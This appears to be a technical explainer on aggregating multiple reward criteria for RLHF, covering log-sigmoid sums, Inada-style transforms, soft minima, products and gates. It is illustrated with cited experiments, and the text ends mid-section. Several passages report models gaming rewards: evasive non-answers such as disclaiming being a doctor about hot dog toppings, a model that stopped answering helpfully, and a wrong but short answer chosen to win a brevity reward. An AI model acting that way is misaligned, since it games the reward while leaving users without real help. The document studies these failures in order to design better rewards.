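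All of this assumes that σ(r − r_ref) is close to the actual rate at which people prefer the response. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which uses the plain sigmoid as the reward, compared this predicted rate with win rates assigned by another language model. The two agreed well until reward hacking began. After that point, the value inside the logarithm no longer represents a probability that matters to developers.

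### Independence and the Fréchet bounds

The independence assumption applies to judgments of a single response. Helpfulness and harmlessness can still conflict across responses, as they often do, because each response's scores already reflect the conflict. The assumption fails if people who find a given response unhelpful are more likely than others to find it harmful.

Without the assumption, the individual probabilities only limit the joint probability to a range:

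max(p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), 0) ≤ p(good on all) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

*Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) proves both limits, which are known as the Fréchet bounds. The upper bound holds because passing every test cannot be more likely than passing the hardest one. The lower bound holds because the chance of failing at least one test is at most the sum of the chances of failing each. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) states that the lower bound can be reached, so it cannot be raised without knowing more about how the judgments are related.

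With many criteria, the range of possible joint probabilities can be very wide. If a response has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of ten criteria, the product is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, but the true joint probability can be anything from 0 to 0.9. For example, if each of ten annotators objects to the response on a different criterion, every criterion has 90% approval but nobody approves the response as a whole. If one annotator objects on every criterion and the other nine on none, every criterion still has 90% approval, but nine of the ten annotators approve the whole response.

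Treating the criteria as independent can reverse a choice between responses. Suppose one response has a 0.9 probability of passing each of ten criteria, while another is practically certain to pass nine but has only an even chance of passing the tenth, harmlessness. The product rule prefers the second, 0.5 to 0.35. But if the objections to the first response all come from the same tenth of annotators, its true joint probability is 0.9. The rule has then picked a response that half of annotators consider harmful over one that 90% of them approve on every criterion.

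Evidence from essay grading suggests that a judge's scores on different criteria tend to be correlated. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), Sunkavalli had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian exam essays on five competencies. After adjustment for essay quality and judge severity, the average correlation between a judge's five scores was still 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. This is the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every sub-score. Trained human raters show it too, and Sunkavalli warns that its measured size depends heavily on the calibration. Asking for each score in a separate call cut the median correlation among six cheaper models from 0.31 to 0.16.

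Differences in judges' strictness make passing one criterion depend on passing another, even without a halo. Sunkavalli's most lenient and most severe judges differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Suppose that half of all judges pass a response on every criterion, and the other half pass it on each criterion independently with a chance of 0.8. The average chance of passing each criterion is 0.9, but the chance that a randomly chosen judge passes the response on all ten is 0.55, well above the 0.35 given by multiplying the ten averages.

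Whether such dependence matters depends on whose judgments the developer means. If "good on all" means that a different, randomly chosen person checks each criterion and all of them approve, independence holds by construction, because no one person's mood or standards affect more than one judgment. If it means that a single user is satisfied on every criterion, the product will usually be too low. The helpfulness and harmlessness data behind Wang and colleagues' reward models are separate sets of comparisons, which fit the first reading and contain no direct information about the second. A developer who wants the second could ask annotators whether a response is good on every criterion and train a reward model on their answers, but would no longer know which criterion failed.

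### Redundant and dependent criteria

Overlap causes the most trouble when two criteria test the same thing. If "is correct" and "contains no false statements" always receive the same verdict, and each passes with probability p, the chance of passing both is also p. The product rule instead gives p², and a requirement that appears m times contributes pᵐ.

Suppose one response has a 0.8 chance of being accurate and a 0.9 chance of being harmless, and another has chances of 0.9 and 0.75. If each criterion is counted once, the first response has the higher product, 0.72 against 0.675. If the developer includes two differently worded criteria for accuracy, its weight doubles. The second response then scores higher, 0.608 against 0.576, and training favors the response that is less likely to be harmless.

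Long rubrics can easily repeat a requirement by accident. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) addresses this problem in ordinary weighted sums. Its method randomly leaves out some criteria during training so that the model cannot rely on any one of them. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 30% chance of being left out, the requirement disappears only 2.7% of the time. The paper therefore groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole. Grouping would also help a log-sigmoid sum. For example, giving each of m duplicates a weight of 1/m turns pᵐ back into p.

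Similar scores across responses are weaker evidence of redundancy. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric's criteria like exam questions that differ in difficulty but all measure one underlying quality. The verdicts on a response's other criteria helped predict the verdict on the remaining one. Given one response that passed a criterion and one that failed it, the prediction put them in the right order 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' assumption, because good responses tend to pass many tests even if different people judge each test independently. Yazdani and colleagues estimate a single quality from the pattern of verdicts, and a pass on an easy criterion adds little after a pass on a hard one, whereas a log-sigmoid sum treats every criterion as a separate requirement.

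Criteria can also depend on one another by design. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of credit for using evidence, which should shrink if the facts are wrong. Suppose a response has a 0.8 chance of being factual and a 0.8 chance of using evidence properly, and it can do the latter only if it is factual. The probability of both is then 0.8, but multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.64. Multiplying is correct without assuming independence if the second probability is conditional on the first criterion being met, because p(A and B) = p(A) · p(B given A). *UtilityMax Prompting* (Marom, 2026) builds such chains into prompts by asking a language model to estimate the probability of each condition assuming its prerequisites hold.

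Lv and colleagues instead represent the dependencies as a graph. When a prerequisite fails, the method multiplies the dependent criterion's probability by 0.6 if the link is weak and by 0.2 if it is strong. The final reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities, not a joint probability, so high probabilities on some criteria can still compensate for low ones on others. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 72.6 across three benchmarks after training with this reward, compared with 66.4 with an unadjusted sum. The improvement suggests that dependencies between criteria matter in real rubrics, though it doesn't measure how much they distort a log-sigmoid sum.

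### The near-linear region below the reference

How much the rule lets one criterion compensate for another depends on its slope. Since log σ(c) = −log(1 + e^(−c)), the chain rule gives

du/dr = e^(−c) / (1 + e^(−c)) = σ(−c) = σ(r_ref − r).

The slope is the chance that the response is *not* good on the criterion. It is 0.007 five points above the reference, 0.5 at the reference, and 0.993 five points below. It approaches 1 for very bad responses but never exceeds it, whereas a raw score has a slope of 1 everywhere.

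Far below the references, the transformed sum is therefore almost a plain sum.

| Centered scores | Plain sum | Joint probability | Odds in favor of the balanced response, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0.78 | 2.9 |
| (5, −1) | 4 | 0.27 | |
| (−5, −5) | −10 | 0.000045 | 1.12 |
| (−8, −2) | −10 | 0.000040 | |

The odds column gives the factor by which training raises the odds of the balanced response relative to the one below it. Among fairly good responses, the rule scores (2, 2) clearly above (5, −1), and more helpfulness cannot change that, because even a perfectly helpful second response would have a joint probability of 0.27. Among bad responses, (−5, −5) scores barely above (−8, −2). If helpfulness is the second number, raising it from −2 to −1.87 is enough to make the two scores equal, despite a harmlessness score three points lower. Reducing γ would increase both factors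 without changing the trade-off.

This is because the plain sum, as described earlier, compares the probability that a response is good on everything with the probability that it is bad on everything. When a response is almost certain to be bad on everything, the latter probability is close to 1 and barely affects the comparison, so the plain sum approximately depends only on the joint probability that the transformed sum uses.

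This matters most early in training or on difficult prompts, where most responses may fall below the references. A model that is poor on both criteria can gain nearly as much reward by improving the easier one as by improving the one that matters more. The slope for the easier criterion falls only as its score approaches the reference, and the other criterion then becomes relatively more important. A developer might set the references very high to demand better responses, but this would put almost all responses in the linear region, where gains on one criterion can offset losses on the other, which the transform was meant to prevent.

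### An AND without a veto

The log-sigmoid transform acts as an AND by limiting the reward for high scores, not by increasing the penalty for low ones. Its slope never exceeds 1, so lowering a harmlessness score by one point lowers the total by at most one point, which is how much it would lower an unweighted sum of raw scores. An answer that does badly on one criterion fares worse than it would under the raw sum only because its high scores on other criteria add little to the total.

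No finite score gives a response zero probability, so a severe failure on one criterion never disqualifies it. But a response's joint probability cannot exceed its probability on its weakest criterion, so it needs a minimum score on every criterion to tie with a response that exactly matches all the references. That minimum drops as criteria are added. With two criteria, a response with perfect helpfulness ties at a centered harmlessness score of −1.1. With ten, a response that is perfect on the other nine ties at a harmlessness score of −6.9, where annotators would prefer the reference 999 times in 1,000.

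The rule also doesn't measure severity, because a centered score reflects how consistently people prefer the reference, not how much harm a response could do. If the reference is a polite refusal, people might prefer it 99% of the time to both a needlessly rude reply and instructions that could poison someone. Both responses would then score −4.6 and receive the same penalty.

Unlike the log-sigmoid sum, a true veto gives every violating response a probability of zero. Korbak and colleagues describe a dialogue system that must never swear. The developer multiplies the base probability of every response that contains a curse by zero and keeps the probabilities of the other responses in proportion. This is equivalent to setting u to minus infinity for a violation. To decide which criteria need a veto, Marom suggests asking whether a candidate that fails completely on one condition, but is strong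 on all others, would still be in contention. If it would, the log-sigmoid sum is a reasonable way to penalize the failure; if not, the developer needs a separate gate.

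## Concave rewards with explicit thresholds

In a log-sigmoid sum, each extra point adds less to the total as a score rises, but losing a point of harmlessness never lowers the total by more than it would in a raw sum. A developer who worries most about severe failures may want a larger penalty for low scores. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Inada Reward Transformation (IRT), which sets an explicit threshold for a criterion, with diminishing returns above it and a steeper penalty below it. The transform is named after conditions on utility functions that the economist Ken-Ichi Inada introduced in 1963.

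### The formula and its parameters

A utility function describes how much satisfaction a person gets from an amount C of some good, such as bread. Under the Inada conditions, more bread always adds utility, but each extra slice adds less than the one before. The gain from an extra slice shrinks toward zero as C grows, and becomes infinite as C falls to zero. A standard function with these properties is constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

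U(C) = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η), or ln C when η = 1.

Its slope is C^(−η), so returns diminish faster when η is larger. (The paper writes γ for this parameter, but γ already stands for the strength of the KL penalty.) The IRT applies the function only above the threshold τ:

- IRT(r) = U(r − τ + 1) if r > τ
- IRT(r) = β(r − τ) if r ≤ τ

The threshold τ is the score at which the formula switches, β sets the penalty for each point below it, and η sets how quickly gains above it lose value. Because both parts equal zero at τ, a response gets no bonus for crossing the threshold. The slope changes there from β to 1, so the transform is concave only if β is at least 1.

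Despite its name, the IRT does not meet the last Inada condition, which concerns the slope at the lowest possible amount. The added 1 keeps C above 1 wherever the formula uses U, so C never reaches the steep part of the CRRA curve between 0 and 1. Below the threshold, the slope is β at every score. The condition doesn't carry over directly to reward models anyway, because their scores have no lowest value.

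### How far a high score can still compensate

In their main experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness score, with β = 2, η = 1 and τ = 0. A response with helpfulness h and harmlessness s then has a reward of h + ln(1 + s) if s is positive and h + 2s otherwise.

| Helpfulness, harmlessness | Raw sum | Sum with IRT on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.69 |
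| (3, −1) | 2 | 1 |
| (6, −2) | 4 | 2 |

The first two responses have the same raw sum. With the IRT, training at γ = 1 doubles the odds of the balanced response relative to the other. But the third response, which is the least harmless, still has the highest reward. Below the threshold, two points of helpfulness always make up for one point of harmlessness, as in a weighted sum with a weight of 2 on harmlessness. Unlike in such a sum, harmlessness counts for less above the threshold, so a model gains little by making a safe answer even more cautious.

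Transforming helpfulness as well means that a response needs much more of it to make up for a low harmlessness score. The next table shows how much helpfulness a response with a harmlessness score of −2 needs to tie with (1, 1).

| Rule | Helpfulness needed |
|---|---|
| Raw sum | 4 |
| IRT on harmlessness only, β = 2, η = 1 | 5.7 |
| IRT on both, β = 2, η = 1 | 217 |
| IRT on both, β = 2, η = 2 | No amount is enough |
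| Log-sigmoid sum, both references at 0 | No amount is enough |

At η = 2, the utility above the threshold is 1 − 1/(r − τ + 1), which never reaches 1. More generally, any η above 1 gives a ceiling of 1/(η − 1). A ceiling on the utility from helpfulness prevents it from offsetting a severe failure on harmlessness, whereas a steeper penalty alone would only increase the amount of helpfulness needed to offset the failure.

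The IRT has the same problem as a log-sigmoid with a constant reference, because Maura-Rivero and colleagues use one τ for all prompts. In the earlier example, two prompts have equally good responses, but the scores range from 4 to 8 on the first and from −8 to −4 on the second. Moving from the worst response to the best adds 0.59 to the transformed reward on the first prompt and 8 on the second. This 14-fold difference is smaller than the log-sigmoid's, because a logarithm flattens more slowly. Wang and colleagues also object that developers cannot tell whether a constant such as 0 is too high or too low.

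*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also uses a penalty with a fixed slope, rather than one whose strength adapts during training. It applies the threshold to the average cost of a batch of responses, where "cost" is a score for harm, so harmless responses can offset harmful ones. For example, if half the responses in a batch each have a cost of 0, the other half each have a cost of 2 and the threshold is 1, there is no penalty. A threshold on each response, as in the IRT, would penalize the harmful half.

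### The training experiment

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which consists of conversations with two alternative final replies and a human judgment of which is better. They also built both reward models from Gemma 2B. The baseline was trained on the raw sum of the two reward scores. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, then compared the two trained models' responses to about 2,000 test prompts for each criterion.

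The researchers chose the parameters by grid search on validation data, then removed one feature at a time. Win rates in the table exclude ties.

| Setting (τ = 0) | Harmlessness win rate | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness win rate | Helpfulness ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, η = 1 (selected) | 0.75 | 55% | 0.52 | 19% |
| β = 1, η = 1 (no extra penalty) | 0.88 | 82% | 0.07 | 45% |
| β = 2, η = 0 (no diminishing returns) | 0.65 | 52% | 0.60 | 16% |

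With ties included, the judge rated the selected model more harmless than the baseline on about 34% of prompts and less harmless on 11%. It rated the selected model more helpful on 42% and less helpful on 39%. The baseline had also learned some ways to earn reward without answering. When a user asked for hot dog toppings, the baseline wished the user a great day and added that it was not a doctor, while the IRT model suggested onions and garlic powder.

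At face value, the steeper penalty accounts for most of the transform's benefit. Without it, the model often avoided answering, so its helpfulness win rate fell to 0.07. Removing the diminishing returns, which leaves a straight line that becomes twice as steep below zero, reduced harmlessness somewhat but improved helpfulness, and the average of the two win rates barely changed, from 0.635 to 0.625.

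The collapse in helpfulness is hard to explain by the reward, however. With β = 1 and η = 1, harmlessness counts as much below the threshold as it does in the baseline, and less above the threshold, which should make evasive answers less attractive. Other results in the grid are just as irregular. With η = 0, raising β from 2 to 3 reduced the harmlessness win rate from 0.65 to 0.25, even though it increased the penalty for harm.

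Some settings in the grid also show how much results vary when the training objective stays the same. With β = 1 and η = 0, the IRT only subtracts τ from the score, and a constant shift does not change which model is optimal. Yet when the researchers transformed harmlessness this way with τ at −10, −1 and 5, the harmlessness win rates against the baseline were 0.66, 0.47 and 0.67. Another run applied the IRT to helpfulness with τ = −3, which only adds 3 to the baseline's reward. Its win rates were 0.75 on harmlessness and 0.52 on helpfulness, the same as the selected IRT model's.

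The added constant may have affected early training, before the critic had adjusted to it. Whatever the cause, a model trained without diminishing returns or an extra penalty can match the main result, so the experiment is weak evidence that the shape of the transform made the model safer. Reliably telling the settings apart would take several training runs of each.

### Concave and bounded rewards

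A transform is concave if its slope never increases as the score rises, and bounded if its output stays between two fixed limits. A reward can have either property without the other, although developers sometimes treat them as the same protection. The table gives the slopes of four transforms at the reference or threshold and five points below and above it.

| Transform | Slope at −5 | Slope at 0 | Slope at 5 | Highest value | Lowest value |
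|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 1 | 1 | None | None |
| IRT, β = 2, η = 1 | 2 | Changes from 2 to 1 | 0.17 | None | None |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0 | None |
| Sigmoid | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.007 | 1 | 0 |

The plain sigmoid is bounded but concave only above the reference. Fu and colleagues use it for a single reward because very large rewards are hard for PPO's critic to predict, and bounding them limits the variance in what it must predict. With several criteria, each sigmoid is the probability of meeting one criterion, so their sum is the expected number of criteria met, whether or not the judgments are independent. This sum is quite different from an AND, which requires every criterion to be met.

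Suppose one response has probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10 of meeting two criteria, and another has 0.5 and 0.5. The first has the higher sum, 1.05 against 1. But if the judgments are independent, its chance of meeting both is 0.095, against 0.25 for the second. At γ = 1, training on the sum of sigmoids raises the odds of the first response over the second by 5%. Training on the sum of log-sigmoids, which is the logarithm of the product, multiplies the odds of the second over the first by 2.6.

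*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* explains the incentive behind this difference. In a sum, each criterion adds reward at a fixed rate, so with equal weights, correctly deciding whether a patient needs urgent care adds no more than reminding them to drink water. In a product, as within ProRubric's groups, each criterion's rate depends on the others. For the response at (0.95, 0.10), a small increase in the second probability raises the product 9.5 times as much as an equal increase in the first.

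The sigmoid's lower bound protects the critic from extreme values, but it also means that improving a very bad response adds little reward. If a response has a 1% chance of counting as harmless, raising its harmlessness score by one point increases that chance to 2.7%. This raises the sigmoid reward by 0.017 and the log-sigmoid reward by 0.98.

When a criterion has only two possible scores, such as pass and fail, a transform of any shape only changes the criterion's weight, because any two points lie on a straight line. For example, an IRT with β = 2, η = 1 and τ = 0.5 turns scores of 0 and 1 into −1 and 0.41, which has the same effect as a weight of 1.41.

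*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong in a simplified version of GRPO with two pass/fail criteria, one easier to satisfy than the other. If the rule for combining the scores treats the criteria alike and gives some reward for passing only one, training converges on the behavior that reliably passes the easier one. Applying the same increasing transform to each score and adding the results meets both conditions, however concave the transform is. In one of the paper's experiments, a small model trained on the sum of a correctness reward and a brevity reward gave a wrong, eight-token answer to an arithmetic problem.

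### Soft maximin and loss-averse transforms

Researchers had tried similar transforms on simpler agents before the IRT. In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) drew on loss aversion, the tendency to care more about losses than about equal gains. Their main proposal, split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA), uses ln(x + 1) for positive scores, exactly as the IRT does at η = 1 and τ = 0. For zero and negative scores it uses 1 − e^(−x), which gets steeper as the score falls. The slope is 7.4 at −2 and 148 at −5. Because one very low score can dominate the sum, the rule is a "soft" version of maximin, which considers only the lowest score. In the earlier example, a response with a harmlessness score of −2 would need a helpfulness score of about 2,400 to tie with (1, 1).

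Smith and colleagues tested the transforms in small grid worlds where an agent had to finish a task without side effects, such as leaving broken bottles on the floor. They compared SFELLA with a rule that first raises the safety score to a threshold, then maximizes task performance. SFELLA did better during learning in three of four environments. In the fourth, a box-pushing task, SFELLA scored −10.3 and the threshold rule scored 10.8. Multiplying the side-effect score by 10 raised SFELLA's result to 10.9, which shows how much an exponential penalty depends on the units of the scores. The agents also applied the transform to the expected total on each criterion, so a good average could hide a rare disaster.

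A ceiling was a drawback in these experiments too. An older rule, MORE, applies −e^(−x) to all scores, so raising a score that is already high adds little to the total. When the researchers added gold, which never ran down, to a task about balancing food and drink, SFELLA collected more gold than MORE, with little loss of the other resources.

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, bring a soft minimum to language models. They first standardize each criterion's scores within a GRPO group, giving values Z₁, …, Z_M with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on each criterion. A response's advantage is then

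A = −(1/k) · ln[(e^(−kZ₁) + … + e^(−kZ_M)) / M].

This is close to the average of the Z values when k is small and approaches the lowest Z value as k grows. At k = 1, it ranks responses exactly as MORE would if applied to the Z values.

Montero and colleagues trained models on medical questions with 5 to 17 pass/fail criteria per prompt, using five random seeds per setting. At 14 billion parameters, the average final score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, was 0.217 with the soft minimum and 0.042 with the plain average of standardized scores. At 7 billion, the final score was 0.152 with the soft minimum, slightly below the 0.160 with a single overall score from the judge.

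The soft minimum most heavily penalizes failures that are unusual for the group, which may or may not be the ones that matter most. Its improvement over averaging therefore does not necessarily come from more attention to the hardest criteria. Suppose nine in ten responses in a group pass one criterion and only one in ten passes another. Failing the first gives a Z value of −3, but failing the second gives only −0.33, because most responses fail it. At k = 1, failing the easy criterion instead of passing it adds 14 times as much to the sum of exponentials as failing the hard one. The plain average would penalize the two failures equally.

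A criterion with noisy scores can also receive extra weight. When Montero and colleagues added random errors to one criterion's verdicts, the soft minimum gave that criterion 1.19 times an equal share of the weight, while a strict minimum gave it 2.10 times.

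## Geometric means, products and gates

Most of the rules so far transform each score separately and then add the results. A developer can instead multiply the scores, so that a low score on one criterion reduces what all the others contribute. A product of positive scores ranks responses in the same order as the sum of the scores' logarithms, but training on one can produce a different model from training on the other. If any score is zero, the product is also zero, however high the other scores are.

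### Definitions and marginal values

Suppose a response has scores s₁, …, sₙ, each between 0 and 1. Their product is

P = s₁ · s₂ · … · sₙ.

The weighted geometric mean, one of the power means described earlier, is

G = s₁^w₁ · s₂^w₂ · … · sₙ^wₙ.

With equal weights, the geometric mean G is the n-th root of the product P. The two rank responses identically, but G stays on the scale of the individual scores. A response that scores 0.8 on each of ten criteria has a geometric mean of 0.8 and a product of only 0.11.

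A gate treats one criterion differently from the rest. It multiplies the reward for the other criteria by a factor that depends on that one:

R = g(s₁) · f(s₂, …, sₙ).

A hard gate sets g to 1 if s₁ reaches a threshold and to 0 otherwise. A soft gate changes gradually, for example g(s₁) = s₁. The function f can be any aggregation rule, including a plain average, so a developer can rule out compensation for one criterion and still allow it among the others.

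The marginal value of a score is the derivative of the reward with respect to that score. Each rule gives the following marginal values, where g′ is the slope of the gate.

| Rule | Marginal value |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | wᵢ |
| Product | P / sᵢ, the product of the other scores |
| Weighted geometric mean | wᵢ · G / sᵢ |
| Gate, for a criterion inside f | g(s₁) times its marginal value in f |
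| Gate, for the gating criterion | g′(s₁) · f |

For a response with scores of (0.9, 0.9, 0.1), the product has a marginal value of 0.81 for the third score and 0.09 for the first, so a small improvement on the weak criterion raises the reward nine times as much as the same improvement on a strong one. The geometric mean has the same ratio, but it behaves differently when a response is poor on everything. At (0.2, 0.2, 0.1), the marginal value of the third score falls to 0.04 under the product, about a twentieth of its earlier value, but only from 1.44 to 0.53 under the geometric mean. A raw product therefore gives a model little reward for improving responses that are still far from good.

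With a hard gate, improving s₁ earns nothing until it crosses the threshold, and until then no other improvement earns anything either.

### Mapping scores to a positive scale

Multiplying raw reward model scores can rank a bad answer first, because two negative scores have a positive product. In the drain-cleaning example, the safe answer scored (1, 1) and the dangerous one (5, −3), so their products are 1 and −15. But a third answer that is both useless and dangerous, with scores of (−5, −3), has a product of 15 and ranks first.

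Applying the sigmoid to each centered score solves this problem. The three answers then have products of 0.53, 0.047 and 0.0003. Under the same independence assumption, these products are the joint probabilities from the derivation of the log-sigmoid transform. Their logarithms are the log-sigmoid sums.

Many developers instead ask an AI judge for a rating from 1 to 5. How they convert that rating determines whether a rating of 1 acts as a veto. Suppose one response has ratings of (5, 1) and another has (2, 2).

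| Conversion | Product for (5, 1) | Product for (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (rating − 1) / 4 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| rating / 5 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Both conversions normalize the ratings to between 0 and 1, but they rank the two responses in opposite orders. The first turns a rating of 1 into 0, which no other rating can offset.

A change of units does not affect the ranking. But if the reward is the raw product, doubling every score on one criterion doubles every gap between rewards, which has the same effect on the optimal model as halving the KL penalty. If the reward is the logarithm of the product, doubling those scores only adds the same constant to every reward, so the optimal model stays the same.

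### A soft veto

A developer who multiplies scores may expect a zero to act as a veto. Under a KL penalty, that depends on whether the reward is the product or its logarithm. By the exponential formula, training multiplies the odds of response a over response b by

- (P_a / P_b)^(1/γ) if the reward is log P
- exp((P_a − P_b)/γ) if the reward is P.

As P_b approaches zero, the first factor grows without limit, so the logarithmic form assigns zero probability to a zero-score response. The second factor cannot exceed exp(1/γ), because two products can differ by at most 1. The raw product therefore lowers the odds of a zero-score response by no more than this factor, even relative to a perfect response.

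Suppose a base model gives disqualified answers (product 0) nine times as often as perfect ones (product 1).

| γ | Largest factor with P as the reward | Disqualified answer after training on P | After training on log P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 77% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 55% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.04% | 0% |

At γ = 0.5, the optimal model still gives the disqualified answer more than half the time. A weak KL penalty makes the raw product almost a veto, but only if good responses have products near 1. If the best available response scores 0.8 on each of ten criteria, its product is 0.11, and even at γ = 0.1 training raises its odds relative to a disqualified response by a factor of only 2.9. With the geometric mean as the reward, the factor would be about 3,000.

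A hard gate also makes a response less likely without ruling it out, because a reward of zero is only one unit below a reward of 1. To rule out a response entirely, a developer needs a reward of minus infinity or a filter that blocks the response after the model writes it.

The difference is also large for scores that are low but not zero. The two original drain answers have products of 0.53 and 0.047. At γ = 1, training on the product multiplies the odds of the safe answer over the dangerous one by 1.6, while training on its logarithm multiplies them by 11.

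In the logarithmic form, a score of zero gives a reward of minus infinity, which computers cannot average. Developers therefore have to put a floor under the scores, and the floor sets the size of the penalty for a zero. The table shows the GRPO advantages for a group of four responses, with a floor of one millionth.

| Product | Advantage with P as the reward | Advantage with log P as the reward |
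|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.34 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.3 | −0.45 | 0.47 |
| 0 | −1.34 | −1.73 |

With the logarithm, the one failure accounts for most of the spread in the group. GRPO reinforces the response at 0.3 almost as strongly as the one at 0.9, so the model learns to avoid the failure but learns little about what makes a good response better. The raw product separates the good responses more clearly.

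### Zeros and rare successes

If a response scores zero on one criterion, the product is zero, whatever its other scores. With five criteria, a response that fails one and is perfect on the other four gets the same reward as one that fails all five. The geometric mean and the logarithm (without a floor) have the same problem.

When a product of scores is zero, the model can learn more from it if only one score is zero. The marginal value of raising that score is the product of the other scores, so the reward strongly favors fixing the failed criterion. If two scores are zero, fixing either one alone leaves the product at zero, so the model gets no reward unless it fixes both at once.

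When each criterion is pass or fail, responses that pass every criterion can also be very rare. If a model passes each of five criteria 30% of the time, and the criteria are independent, it passes all five in 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of its responses. About 2% of GRPO groups of eight responses then contain one that passes all five. In the other 98%, every product is zero and the group has no effect on the model beyond any KL penalty.

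| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all five | Groups of eight with at least one full pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.24% | 2% |
| 60% | 7.8% | 48% |
| 80% | 33% | 96% |

A reward that counts how many criteria a response meets doesn't have this problem. Even at 30%, more than 99.9% of groups contain responses with different counts. Larger groups help the product reward only slowly. With 64 responses, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, the chance that at least one meets every criterion is only 14%. Positive correlation between the criteria would help more, because the same responses would tend to meet all of them.

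Scores that vary continuously and never reach zero also avoid the problem, since the products in a group will almost always differ. However, GRPO may then exaggerate small differences. If one response in a group of eight has a product of 0.001 and the other seven have products of zero, the first gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if its product were 1.

### Training on a geometric mean

In drug design, a molecule that improves on one property and fails on another may be useless. In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained language models to edit molecules so that some predicted properties improve by a required margin while others stay within a tolerance band. Each task has three to five properties, such as liver toxicity or the ability to reach the brain.

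For a property that should increase, the score is σ(α(v − T)), where v is the predicted value and T is the target. The slope α is inversely proportional to the required margin, so a property with a wide range does not count for more than one with a narrow range. For a property that should stay the same, the score is the product of two sigmoids, one for each edge of the band. The reward is the geometric mean of these scores. Its logarithm is an average of log-sigmoids, so the reward ranks molecules the same way a sum of log-sigmoids would, with the targets and band edges in place of reference scores.

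Suppose α is 5 divided by the margin and four properties need to improve. One molecule exceeds three targets by a full margin but leaves the fourth property unchanged, one margin short of its target. Its scores are 0.993, 0.993, 0.993 and 0.007. Another molecule exactly meets all four targets, so it scores 0.5 on each. The first molecule has the higher arithmetic mean, 0.75 to 0.5, but the second has the higher geometric mean, 0.5 to 0.28.

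The researchers started from a version of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, that others had already fine-tuned on this kind of task. They used GRPO to train a separate copy on each reward.

| Training reward | Required changes achieved | All properties at desired levels | Similarity to the original molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.7% | 14.4% | 0.58 |
| Arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 11.2% | 0.35 |
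| Geometric mean | 39.7% | 17.1% | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean with sigmoid scaling | 48.9% | 25.1% | 0.59 |

Training on the arithmetic mean made the model worse than it was at the start, and training on the geometric mean made it better. But this comparison did not use sigmoid scaling. One of the ten properties has a required margin of 1.0, while the others have margins of 0.1 or 0.2, so that property can easily dominate an unscaled sum. A geometric mean isn't affected by such differences in units. The published comparison doesn't include a run with the arithmetic mean of the sigmoid scores, which would have shown how much of the gap came from multiplying and how much from mismatched scales.

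Gao, Jeon and colleagues attribute the further gain in success rate from sigmoid scaling, from 39.7% to 48.9%, to removing the mismatch in scales. This explanation is incomplete, because multiplying a property by a constant would not change how a geometric mean ranks molecules. The sigmoid also levels off above the target, so further improvement adds almost nothing to the reward. This second explanation fits the results, since the average relative improvement in the properties fell from 108.4 to 96.1 even as the success rate rose. But in a variant that used a soft minimum, sigmoid scaling raised both the success rate, from 37.3% to 47.0%, and the average improvement, from 104.2 to 110.4.

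The researchers used the same programs to predict the molecules' properties during training and in the final evaluation, so the success rates do not show whether the molecules would work in a laboratory. They also generated 20 candidates for each starting molecule and selected one that met the requirements if there was one. A rate of 48.9% therefore means that the model found at least one suitable candidate for about half of the starting molecules.

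The researchers attribute the arithmetic mean's failure to the combinations of scores that a model can reach. The shape of this trade-off determines whether adding and multiplying the scores lead to different choices. If the best reachable pairs lie on the curve x² + y² = 1, which bulges outward, both the sum and the product are highest at (0.71, 0.71). If they lie on √x + √y = 1, which bends inward, the sum is highest at (1, 0) or (0, 1), while the product is highest at (0.25, 0.25). Multiplying therefore matters most when balancing the scores greatly reduces their total. In this example, it avoids a score of zero on one criterion by accepting a low score on both.

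Weighted sums do not always fail this way. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained two open-weight models to turn written descriptions into diagrams of business processes. They normalized scores for correct syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description before combining them into a reward. Reinforcement learning improved syntax and readability for both models and largely preserved faithfulness. Equal weights worked better than weights that emphasized one criterion. Extra weight did not improve the emphasized criterion and sometimes caused the model to settle on a narrow range of poor diagrams. The contrast with the molecule results suggests that a sum of well-scaled scores may be a much stronger baseline than a sum of raw ones, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

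### Products inside a larger sum

A developer can multiply only those criteria that depend on one another and add the rest. Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, used this design to train a 14-billion-parameter model that helps financial advisers by calling software tools, for example to look up a client's portfolio. The reward has four terms:

R = format + correctness + efficiency + compliance.

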